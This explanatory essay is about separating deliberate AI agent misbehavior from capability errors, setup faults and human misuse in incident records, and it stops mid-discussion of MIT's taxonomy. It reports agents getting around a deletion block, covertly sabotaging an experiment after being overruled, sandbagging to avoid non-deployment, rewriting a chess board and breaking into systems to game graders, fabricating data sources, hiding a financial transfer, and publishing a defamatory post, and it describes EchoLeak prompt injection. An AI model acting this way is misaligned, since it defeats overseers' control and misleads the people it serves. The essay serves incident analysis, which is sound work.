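# Telling deliberate AI misbehavior apart from ordinary failure in incident records

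## What an incident record has to separate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on the world, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Most agents today combine a language model, a set of tools (a browser, a command line, an email account) and scaffolding, the software that passes text between the model and the tools. A user sets a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent picks the steps. Because the agent takes real actions, its failures can cause real damage. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of transcripts that users posted on the social network X, describes agents that deleted production databases, sent about $270,000 worth of crypto tokens to a stranger and caused a 13-hour outage in Amazon's cloud infrastructure.

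An incident record has to include what happened and why, and the why is usually harder to establish. A deleted folder looks the same whether the model misread its instructions, an administrator gave it a permission it shouldn't have had, a person deliberately used the agent to delete the files, or the model deleted them despite clear indications that this was forbidden.

### Incidents, near misses and records

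People who collect AI incidents disagree on what counts as one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. The OECD, which runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news, also requires actual harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the word "incident" for events that injured people, disrupted critical infrastructure, breached rights or damaged property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors build from news stories, court filings and public submissions, uses a broader definition. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes any "alleged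 harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that statutes mostly define narrower classes of event.

Near harm, or a near miss, needs its own definition because almost any error might have hurt someone. Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and something outside the system that stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its built-in safeguard worked. By the same test, if a permission check stops an agent from deleting a folder, the event would probably stay out of the archive, even though someone watching for deliberate misbehavior would want to know that the agent tried to delete something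 off limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven design choices for a reporting system, including how far a risk must have materialized before anyone reports it. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

An incident record is a stored, structured account of one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It differs from a report, which Atherton and McGregor define as a source, such as a news story, a court filing or a post by someone who lost files. One record can have several reports. Editors write the record themselves, usually as a paragraph of about 500 characters, with separate fields for the date, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed party and the systems involved. An incident taxonomy is a set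 of categories for sorting these records. Some taxonomies sort by harm, such as financial loss or injury, and others by cause. Sidhu and colleagues see no conflict in using both on one archive, since what harm occurred and what caused it are different questions. However, only a taxonomy of causes requires someone to decide why an agent did what it did.

Developers read incident records to learn what to repair, and some publish their own. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving its agents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Regulators read the records to see whether existing rules cover what is going wrong. Researchers use them to count incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models,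 lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Insurers also have reason to read the records, because the cause of a loss can decide whether a policy pays. A developer can check a doubtful label against its own logs, but other readers mostly have to rely on the label.

### What happened, who acted, and why

Three questions are easy to confuse in an incident record: what happened, who or what acted, and why. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) is a useful case for separating them. In November 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment with a built-in agent, asked the agent to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can rebuild. The agent deleted the whole D: drive, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Accounts agree on nearly all of this but differ on the victim. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's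 Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes a photographer and "non-developer", while TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* calls the victim a developer.

Actor attribution is a finding about which system or person performed an action. For the drive wipe this is simple, because the agent ran the command. It is harder in another of Shaffer Shane and colleagues' cases, in which Claude, Anthropic's model, generated a message authorizing the deployment of a website, deployed the site, deleted files along the way, and then told the user that the authorization had come from the user. Anyone who relied on Claude's account would have wrongly blamed the user.

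Explaining why the agent acted requires causal attribution, and the public records contain little information about that. A machine classifier assigned the archive's labels for the drive wipe, "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness". Atherton and McGregor advise human editors to leave their own reading of intent out of the description. The OECD's entry, also machine-written, describes a malfunction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise write that the agent misinterpreted the request, yet they count the wipe among their 698 "scheming-related" incidents. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. The study's wider label also covers conduct that departs from the user's intent without any concealment, so including the wipe doesn't amount to an accusation of scheming. Even so, an event qualifies only if a scheming-related explanation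 looks more plausible than a mundane one, and a misread instruction is a very mundane explanation.

Deliberate misbehavior is hard to tell apart from ordinary failure partly because incident records often lack the necessary evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that public archives depend on news coverage and voluntary submissions. These sources rarely include an agent's activity logs or its chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before it acts or answers. That text may not reflect what drives the model's behavior.

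### Four causes, often together

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups risks by who, if anyone, had bad intent, because defenses against a hostile person, a hostile model and an honest mistake differ considerably. Its categories are misuse, misalignment and mistakes, plus structural risks, where no single party is at fault. It has no separate category for the setup around the model, which an incident record can hardly omit.

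That addition makes four possible causes. A capability error is harm that arises because the model misunderstood, forgot or could not do the task. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it, because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An operational fault is harm that arises from the setup, such as a wrong permission or an open network path. Ezell and colleagues' examples include agents with more tool access than the task needs, agents that cannot see all the error messages their own code produces, and security scanners that miss a malicious instruction. In human misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, and the system may work as designed. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a deepfake used in a scam.

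Deliberate misbehavior is conduct that departs from what a model's principals (the developer, operator and user whose instructions it is meant to follow) allow and that is best explained by the goal it serves. The term does not imply consciousness and, unlike scheming, does not require secrecy. In the case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored highest, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the human maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. Its owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such a post. The agent acted openly, but the post is still hard to describe as a failure to understand the task.

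Not everyone separates misbehavior from error. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions* summarizes an expert report that puts reliability problems and possible loss of control under one heading, "malfunctions".

The causes also overlap. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not a categorization and that many concrete scenarios will mix them. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain in which design choices and the conditions at the time lead to an error by the agent, the last step before the harm. The drive wipe fits this model. The agent misread the request, but it was also running in what TechRadar calls Turbo mode, and it issued a system-level command without checking with the user. The files would probably have survived if the agent had read the request correctly or had been required to check first.

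Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, are harder to classify. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters, that some prompts were misconfigured, and that the institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring. These details point to the setup. But in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, and a bad configuration does not fully explain that.

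An outside attacker can also contribute to an incident. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let hidden instructions in an email extract private data from the assistant. Ezell and colleagues trace it to the planted instructions, scaffolding that did not filter them, and the model. They cannot explain the model's part further because public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognized them and complied anyway.

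### Two deletions

Two events in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection show why a record should separate causes even if they mix this freely. One is the drive wipe. In the other, an AI system recognized that a restriction barred it from deleting files and, against the user's intent, deleted them in a way the restriction did not cover. Both agents deleted files that the user wanted to keep, though the study does not give the size of the loss in the second case. If a record included only what happened and who acted, the two events would look nearly the same.

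The drive wipe and the blocked deletion need largely different repairs. For the drive wipe, the developer wants a model that interprets "clear the cache" correctly and a confirmation step before any command that the user cannot undo. Shah and colleagues list similar mitigations for mistakes: more capable models, automatic checks that verify an action is safe, staged deployment, and no deployment where the stakes are extreme. Little of this helps with the blocked deletion, where the agent got past a safeguard that was already in place. The agent could try to get past a confirmation prompt too, and a more capable model might well be better at finding a way around it. That case calls for a change in training, so that the model treats a block as an instruction to stop, and for monitoring that detects attempts to get around blocks.

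The contrast is imperfect. Tighter access control and good backups would have limited the damage in either case. The blocked deletion could also have been a capability error: the agent may have mistaken the restriction for a technical glitch, of the kind coding agents routinely work around, and missed that it expressed what the user wanted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' one-sentence description of the event doesn't rule this out, and they concede that the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals is "inherently blurred".

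Mislabeling an incident leads engineers to fix the wrong problem and distorts incident counts. If a developer files the blocked deletion as a capability error, engineers will work on the model's comprehension, and the next version may go around the next block. If a developer files a capability error as deliberate misbehavior, engineers will retrain the model's goals when a confirmation prompt would have been enough. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 scheming-related incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, and they acknowledge that wider use of agents or changed reporting habits could explain the rise. Each misread instruction included in those counts makes growth in ordinary use look more like growth in misbehavior, while misbehavior filed as a bug hides a real trend. The study compares small cases, such as agents ignoring instructions or taking permissions they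 do not need, to aviation near misses, which can reveal a systemic fault before an aircraft crashes. If developers file these cases as capability errors, a reader looking for such a pattern will miss it.

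## What "deliberate" can mean for a model

An investigator can call the blocked deletion deliberate and the drive wipe a mistake without taking a view about the two models' minds, if they have any. Showing that conduct departed from what the model's principals allow mostly means comparing it with the instructions. It is harder to show that the conduct is best explained by the goal it serves, but some accounts of intention and deception rely only on how conduct changes when circumstances change, so they apply to programs as well as people.

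### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn.

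In symbols, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π′ some other policy it could have followed, EU the expected utility to the agent, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some available π′,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes meets the condition. The clause about smaller sets keeps side effects out. Y has to be a set because an agent can have several reasons, none sufficient alone: Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of the three. The full definition also fixes Y only in circumstances where the agent's own choice brings it about, so a lucky accident doesn't count as intended.

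Suppose an agent has to finish a software build on a full disk, and a rule bars it from deleting the user's files. It gets 1 if the build finishes and 0 if not, less 0.1 for the effort of getting around the rule. Deleting the files (π) is therefore worth 0.9, and stopping to ask a user who does not reply (π′) is worth 0. If the files were going to disappear whatever the agent did, the build would finish even if it only asked, so asking would be worth 1. That is at least as good as the 0.9 from deleting, so the agent intended the deletion, as a means to the build. If instead the user were going to miss a deadline whatever the agent did, asking would still be worth 0, so the missed deadline was a side effect. It is better for an investigator to ask whether the model intended the forbidden act than whether it intended the harm, because the answer to the second question will nearly always be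 no.

The utilities and outcomes in the formula are the agent's own view of the situation, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues use a standard case from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him that way. If the Antigravity agent took its command to cover only the cache, it was in a similar position, because it did not expect the command to wipe the drive.

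Nobody can read a utility function off a deployed language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition. Suppose Γ maps a situation M to the system's policy. The system behaviorally intends an outcome Y if guaranteeing Y in advance would change its policy, that is, if Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed), again for the smallest such Y. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 that a user was having a heart attack and wondered about chewing aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to medical help. They prove that the behavioral and utility definitions coincide if the system acts optimally under every such change and changes policy only for a strict gain. Real models meet those assumptions approximately at best.

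Even a thermostat that stops heating once the room is warm would pass the test, and Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. The worse problem is that the added sentence can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated a French text for a user, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive described in the text. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. More likely, the model learned from the extra sentence what the text was, or the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

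### Deception as an effect on someone else

Researchers who study deception can likewise define it by what happens inside the system or by what the system does. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) follows animal behavior research in leaving out intent, and defines deception as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behavior in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it more narrowly as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They distinguish this from two simpler things that resemble it. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Tactical deception, by contrast,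 depends on its effect on the other party's beliefs, so one can test for it by varying those beliefs. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a check of this kind on two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen. Each played a trading system that received an inside tip and then had to report to a manager, who in one version knew nothing about the source of the trade and in the other already knew of the tip. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. Something in both models responds to whether a falsehood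 could mislead, but an investigator who tried only one phrasing could easily miss it.

The most usable definition for filing incidents may be the one in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents with tools. It covers statements to the user that materially mislead about the task, the agent's actions or their outcome, whether by falsification, concealment or equivocation, as judged against the execution record. Task failure alone does not count, nor does honest uncertainty, a disclosed gap, or reliance on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to doubt. Silence counts only if the model knew the omitted fact, the fact mattered, and its omission misled the user.

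This establishes that a user was misled, but not why. Shkolnikov's counterexample is a machine that flips two coins to decide whether it will trade on inside information and whether it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. That output looks like a lie, but the machine did not produce it because of what the lie would achieve.

### Four tests

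To decide whether a goal explains an agent's conduct, an investigator can check whether the conduct changes when its payoff changes, whether the agent pursues the same end by different routes, whether it hid the conduct, and whether it could have acted differently.

The payoff test comes from Ward and colleagues, and it matters most because it bears directly on the definition. The investigator secures the goal in advance, or makes the misconduct useless, and sees whether the misconduct stops. The investigator must also check that the model has represented the new payoff correctly. Shkolnikov told the trading system to maximize returns and then varied whether hiding the tip preserved or forfeited the gains. The instruction increased concealment even when concealment lost money, which suggests that concealment was not a means to the stated goal. But checks on whether the models had represented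 the payoff correctly fell short, so the result is only exploratory.

If a model reaches the same result by different methods, that is some evidence that it is pursuing a goal rather than following a habit. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In one run it replaced an input file with zeros so that the experiment ran normally but did nothing. In others it edited configuration files or rewrote code. A fixed habit does not explain this variety well. Repetition alone is weaker evidence, because a model that has misunderstood an instruction can make the same mistake every time.

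Concealment is strong evidence that an act was deliberate, since hiding an act makes little sense unless something in the model represents it as unwelcome. Eleven of Gemini's 19 interventions were covert. Before the file swap, it wrote in its chain of thought that canceling the job would alert the team and concluded, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." But most models that interfered told the team what they had done. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and never acted covertly. Those interventions were unauthorized and hard to call accidents, so an investigator who requires concealment before recording an act as deliberate will miss many cases. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures and tuned it against particular models, so the counts show that the behavior recurs but are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

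The question "Could it have done otherwise?" covers both ability and opportunity. Similar runs can help establish ability. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading final payout figure, then removed a $35,000 transfer to the founder from the company's records. In a similar run, the same model spotted the problem and refused to send the notice, so an inability to see the problem probably doesn't explain the first run. Opportunity depends on the setup. A forbidden act reveals less about the model when no permitted option is available than when the model has an easy, legitimate way to finish or stop.

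### Cases that strain the tests

A wrong number in a report may be a fabrication or a hallucination, which is a falsehood that the model produces without any sign that it had better information. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents by two Georgetown University researchers drawing on criminology, describes a fabrication. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model failed to retrieve some county earnings data, then supplied nine values and said that it had transcribed them from a chart on the website. Its account of its own actions was false, and the record of those actions was in its context, so the accuracy of the values hardly matters here. If the model had offered half-remembered figures as estimates, that would naturally be labeled a capability error, or no incident at all. The payoff test would be to rerun the task with a statement that a blank answer is acceptable.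 OpenAI responded to fabrications like this one by changing its grading, which suggests that it thought the old grading had rewarded them.

Chance complicates this, because a language model draws each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution and can therefore give an answer other than the one it ranks highest. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. In most cases, the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. Where they did not, about one response in five was false, even though the models often ranked the true answer higher. One false "no" in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of anything. Nine invented values with an invented source are harder to attribute to a bad draw, although an early bad draw becomes part of the text from which the model generates the rest.

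Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, because they had made no choice until they were asked. When the context contained a secret choice, the models put about 99.9 percent of their probability on it. An agent's apology or explanation after an incident may likewise be composed on the spot.

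Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, looks just like inability in a single run. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses two experiments. In one, a model was instructed to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. It could have answered correctly, but it was following instructions, so this isn't misbehavior. In the other, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. Its score fell, and its chain of thought mentioned the need to underperform, so it was responding to an incentive. To rule out inability, an investigator has to test the model on a version of the task without the incentive. Even then, a poor score may only mean that the investigator hasn't found how to elicit the skill.

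A model can also deliberately give a wrong answer and say so. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma a hazardous biology question from a user who claimed to be building a weapon and demanded a one-letter reply. Gemma gave the wrong letter, then added that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. They doubt that this was deception, since a deceiver would be unlikely to announce it, but they allow that Gemma might have been trying to deceive and was bad at hiding it.

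Reward hacking means exploiting the signal that scores a task instead of doing the task. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which OpenAI's o3, playing chess against a strong engine, tried to rewrite the board state in 74 percent of games. Models in the study did this especially when told that normal play could not win, so they cheated more when cheating was more useful. The study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these could just be bad chess. Rewriting the board meets the definition of deliberate misbehavior if the principals wanted a fair game. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a goal at odds with its training, which may have rewarded this behavior. In that case, the first thing to fix is how the task is scored.

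An investigator who infers motive from the real payoffs can be misled when the agent was wrong about them. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, which Lemieux and Abouzeid summarize, most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they stated in their reasoning that the grader also checked the method, which it did not. The break-in gained them nothing under the real scoring, but it had a purpose under the scoring as they represented it. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agent was looking for solutions to cheat with, so the motive is still in dispute, but on either account the agents were pursuing a score.

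### Recklessness and biased reasoning

The last hard case is a model that reasons its way to a convenient belief. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated its ability to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. Adding signs that the attack was unauthorized significantly reduced the rate of attacks. This can be read as an error, because better information improved the conduct, but the misjudgment also let the agent continue. Anthropic calls this pattern "biased reasoning" and calls persisting despite likely harm "recklessness".

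Investigators can test for biased reasoning by giving the model equally strong evidence for stopping and for continuing, then checking whether it treats them alike. A model that is merely poor at judging scope should err in both directions, sometimes refusing targets that are plainly allowed. A model that accepts weak evidence that it is in a simulation but requires proof that its environment is real is biased toward continuing. This bias could come from training that rewarded finished tasks, and the model could have it without representing the true answer and suppressing it.

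Recklessness covers cases that Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out on purpose. Their definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. It excludes Bob's destruction of the car, even though he foresaw it, and the missed deadline in the disk example. Some legal definitions add indirect intent for side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance. Recklessness is a weaker standard still, because the harm need only be likely. GPT-5.5's first run for the founder was arguably reckless. The model had seen the transfer, a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice without approval, and an investor's question about the figure. It continued anyway, but never wrote that it was helping to hide anything.

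A reviewer who can choose only "error" or "scheming" has to misfile such cases. The GPT-5.5 run doesn't fit "error" well because the warning signs were already in the context, and it doesn't fit "scheming" well because nobody has found a hidden goal behind it. Recklessness and biased reasoning also need different fixes. A reckless model needs training that gives more weight to warning signs, or a hard stop when they appear. For biased reasoning, it helps to state explicitly what is in scope, which leaves less ambiguity to exploit, and reviewers should be wary of the model's own account of what it believed.

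### The skeptical case

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took it for a new compound noun. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. The field collapsed soon after. Summerfield and colleagues' argument about AI can be set out in five steps.

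It starts from people's tendency to read intentions into anything that moves or talks in the right way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people who watched an animation of triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have an extra motive to see scheming in a model's behavior.

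Second, much of the evidence is anecdotal. In the famous story of GPT-4 hiring a human worker to solve a test meant to block bots and falsely claiming to be blind, a researcher suggested the hiring service and did the browsing. The full prompts are not public.

Third, many studies lack a control condition. No model behaves perfectly, so an example of imperfect behavior rules out few explanations. The experiment in which a model was told to underperform can't rule out the ordinary explanation that models follow instructions.

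Fourth, researchers lack a theory that separates scheming from obedience. Many scenarios give a model two conflicting goals inside a menacing story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest replacing the story with a choice of desserts. If a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat.

Finally, the vocabulary implies more than the findings show. For example, a model may be able to tell test transcripts from real ones without "knowing" that it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the evidence available in mid-2025 could not support strong claims either way about scheming. They do not conclude that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

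One reply from researchers is that a single case is enough to show that something can happen, which is what matters for worst-case planning. Summerfield and colleagues answer that when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, only a pattern of calls can show whether the player is cheating or misjudged one ball. Their point is reasonable, and it applies fully to incident records, which usually hold one event each. It is also a reason to rerun the event, which is possible with a model but not with a tennis player.

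Summerfield and colleagues reasonably reject the argument that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, since a claim's importance doesn't make it more likely to be true. A developer can take precautions against a possible cause without recording it as established.

The evidence has also improved since they wrote. Shkolnikov's comparison of informed and uninformed managers is the kind of control they asked for. Their institute later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Because the total number of runs is known, we can calculate how often this happened, which the ape researchers could not do with their reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that inability becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behavior as models get better at complex tasks.

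Role-play remains a serious objection to calling a model's deception deliberate, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues found that larger, newer models mostly considered the prompts in one honesty benchmark implausible as real instructions, and when Gemini answered one of them, it wrote stage directions for its character. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows a deceptive goal originating in the model. Compared with supplying only a goal and a reason to hide, spelling out a deceptive tactic in the prompt increased concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so an investigator should read the prompt before blaming the model. But a record does not have to trace a goal to its source. If the operator supplied the tactic, the case leans toward human misuse, whereas if training instilled it, the developer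 still has to fix a model that deceives people.

### Accidents without a plan

A different skeptical argument accepts that models fail badly and denies that the failures serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research from Anthropic's fellowship program, measured how far errors repeat themselves. They ran each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error in two:

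error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it keeps picking the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the variance summed over all tasks divided by the total error, so 0 means that every error is consistent and 1 means that none is. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because pursuit of a wrong goal shows up as bias, and advanced AI will do long, hard tasks, the paper infers that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

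The second premise holds up fairly well. Hägele and colleagues found more incoherence in longer attempts even when they compared attempts at the same question, so the tendency of harder questions to draw longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, though the trend was noisy, less consistent on the hardest ones.

Critics mostly dispute what the paper infers from its results. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper shifts from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one, and that no result from its experiments could have supported conclusions about future alignment. Similarly, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure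 modes* argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and fixes. In response to the charge that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, co-author Sohl-Dickstein said that a schemer would consistently reach an outcome its developers do not want, and would therefore show up as bias.

That reply works only if a scheming model misbehaves in most runs. The UK institute counted such actions in fewer than one run in ten, so much of that misconduct would register as variance. Yet in one of those runs, the model invented several identities to win a software maintainer's approval, a long sequence of steps that all served the same goal. A model can therefore act with purpose within a run even if its behavior varies between runs, and an incident record concerns a single run. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose scoring they thought matched the intended goal. They expect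 consistent error to dominate where it doesn't, so they consider reward hacking a more important research target. Their result gives an investigator good reason to expect accidents in long tasks and to rerun the event, but a failure to reproduce the conduct does not show that it was an accident.

### Deviance without a mind

Lemieux and Abouzeid propose leaving intent out of incident descriptions. They call a system deviant when it departs from a rule held by a specified audience, such as the user, the developer or the owner of an affected system. Whoever describes an incident has to name the rule and the audience, because an act that a developer tolerates may still break a third party's rules. They use verbs like "believed" to report what a reasoning trace contains, without making claims about mental states. They also treat biased reasoning and recklessness as names for patterns, not traits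 of a model.

They borrow their main idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people innovate when a society stresses a goal more than the legitimate means of reaching it. In each of the three large groups of incidents they examine, an agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and substituted one of its own. An investigator can therefore look for things that leave traces: the goal, what blocked it, which other routes were open, and who could have seen and overruled the choice. This approach also avoids the overblown vocabulary that Summerfield and colleagues complain about.

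But deviance can't replace the distinction between error and deliberate conduct. Lemieux and Abouzeid's cases include the invented identities and an agent at Anthropic that deleted other people's computing jobs, probably by accident. Both departed from a rule. The drive wipe and the blocked deletion are also deviant in this sense, and telling them apart still requires the payoff test or one of the other three tests.

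## How existing AI incident taxonomies file these cases

Most people who file incidents cannot run those tests, because they work from news stories and other public accounts and have no access to the model. They choose from a taxonomy's categories instead. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries: a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a taxonomy of technical causes; and a pair of taxonomies from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The database leaves responsibility for each taxonomy with its contributors, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none of them covers every incident. The OECD monitor, METR's catalog and a newer registry for agents have their own taxonomies.

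The matplotlib case is a good test for all of these taxonomies because its cause is still in doubt, even after the person who ran the agent gave an account of it.

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun sent a small performance improvement to matplotlib, which volunteers maintain. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents with little supervision. The project had labeled the task "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026) and set it aside to help beginners get started. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the submission because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and gatekeeping, and linked to it from the discussion. It later posted an apology but left the first post up.

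Six days after the post, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduces the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Between those two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably a slip for "did not", but nobody can check it against a log. The operator had also rotated between models from several providers, so no single developer has a full record.

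The statement came with the agent's "soul" document, a file of standing instructions that sets its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI. The evidence for the first account is that the code submission, the post and the apology all came within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the agent's prose differs greatly from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent throughout, and may have made up the soul document.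 The estimates are one man's, and he was the target of the post, but he gives the evidence on each side.

All four causes are possible here. The post served the agent's aim of getting its code accepted, which points to deliberate misbehavior, though it is unclear whether an operator who said "respond how you want" had ruled out such a post. If the operator wrote the combative lines in the soul document, the setup is part of the cause. If the operator ordered the post, this was human misuse. The post also contained invented facts, which is a capability error regardless of who wanted it published.

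### Conflicting goals or lack of capability

MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk and separates deliberate misbehavior from capability error within its seventh domain, AI system safety. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", as covering systems whose actions go against ethical standards or against what people want or value, above all the people who design or use the system. People may have introduced the behavior during development, for instance through reward hacking, and the system may use deception or manipulation to gain power or reach some other goal.

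Subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers "AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". These failures can have serious consequences, particularly in critical applications or "areas that require moral reasoning".

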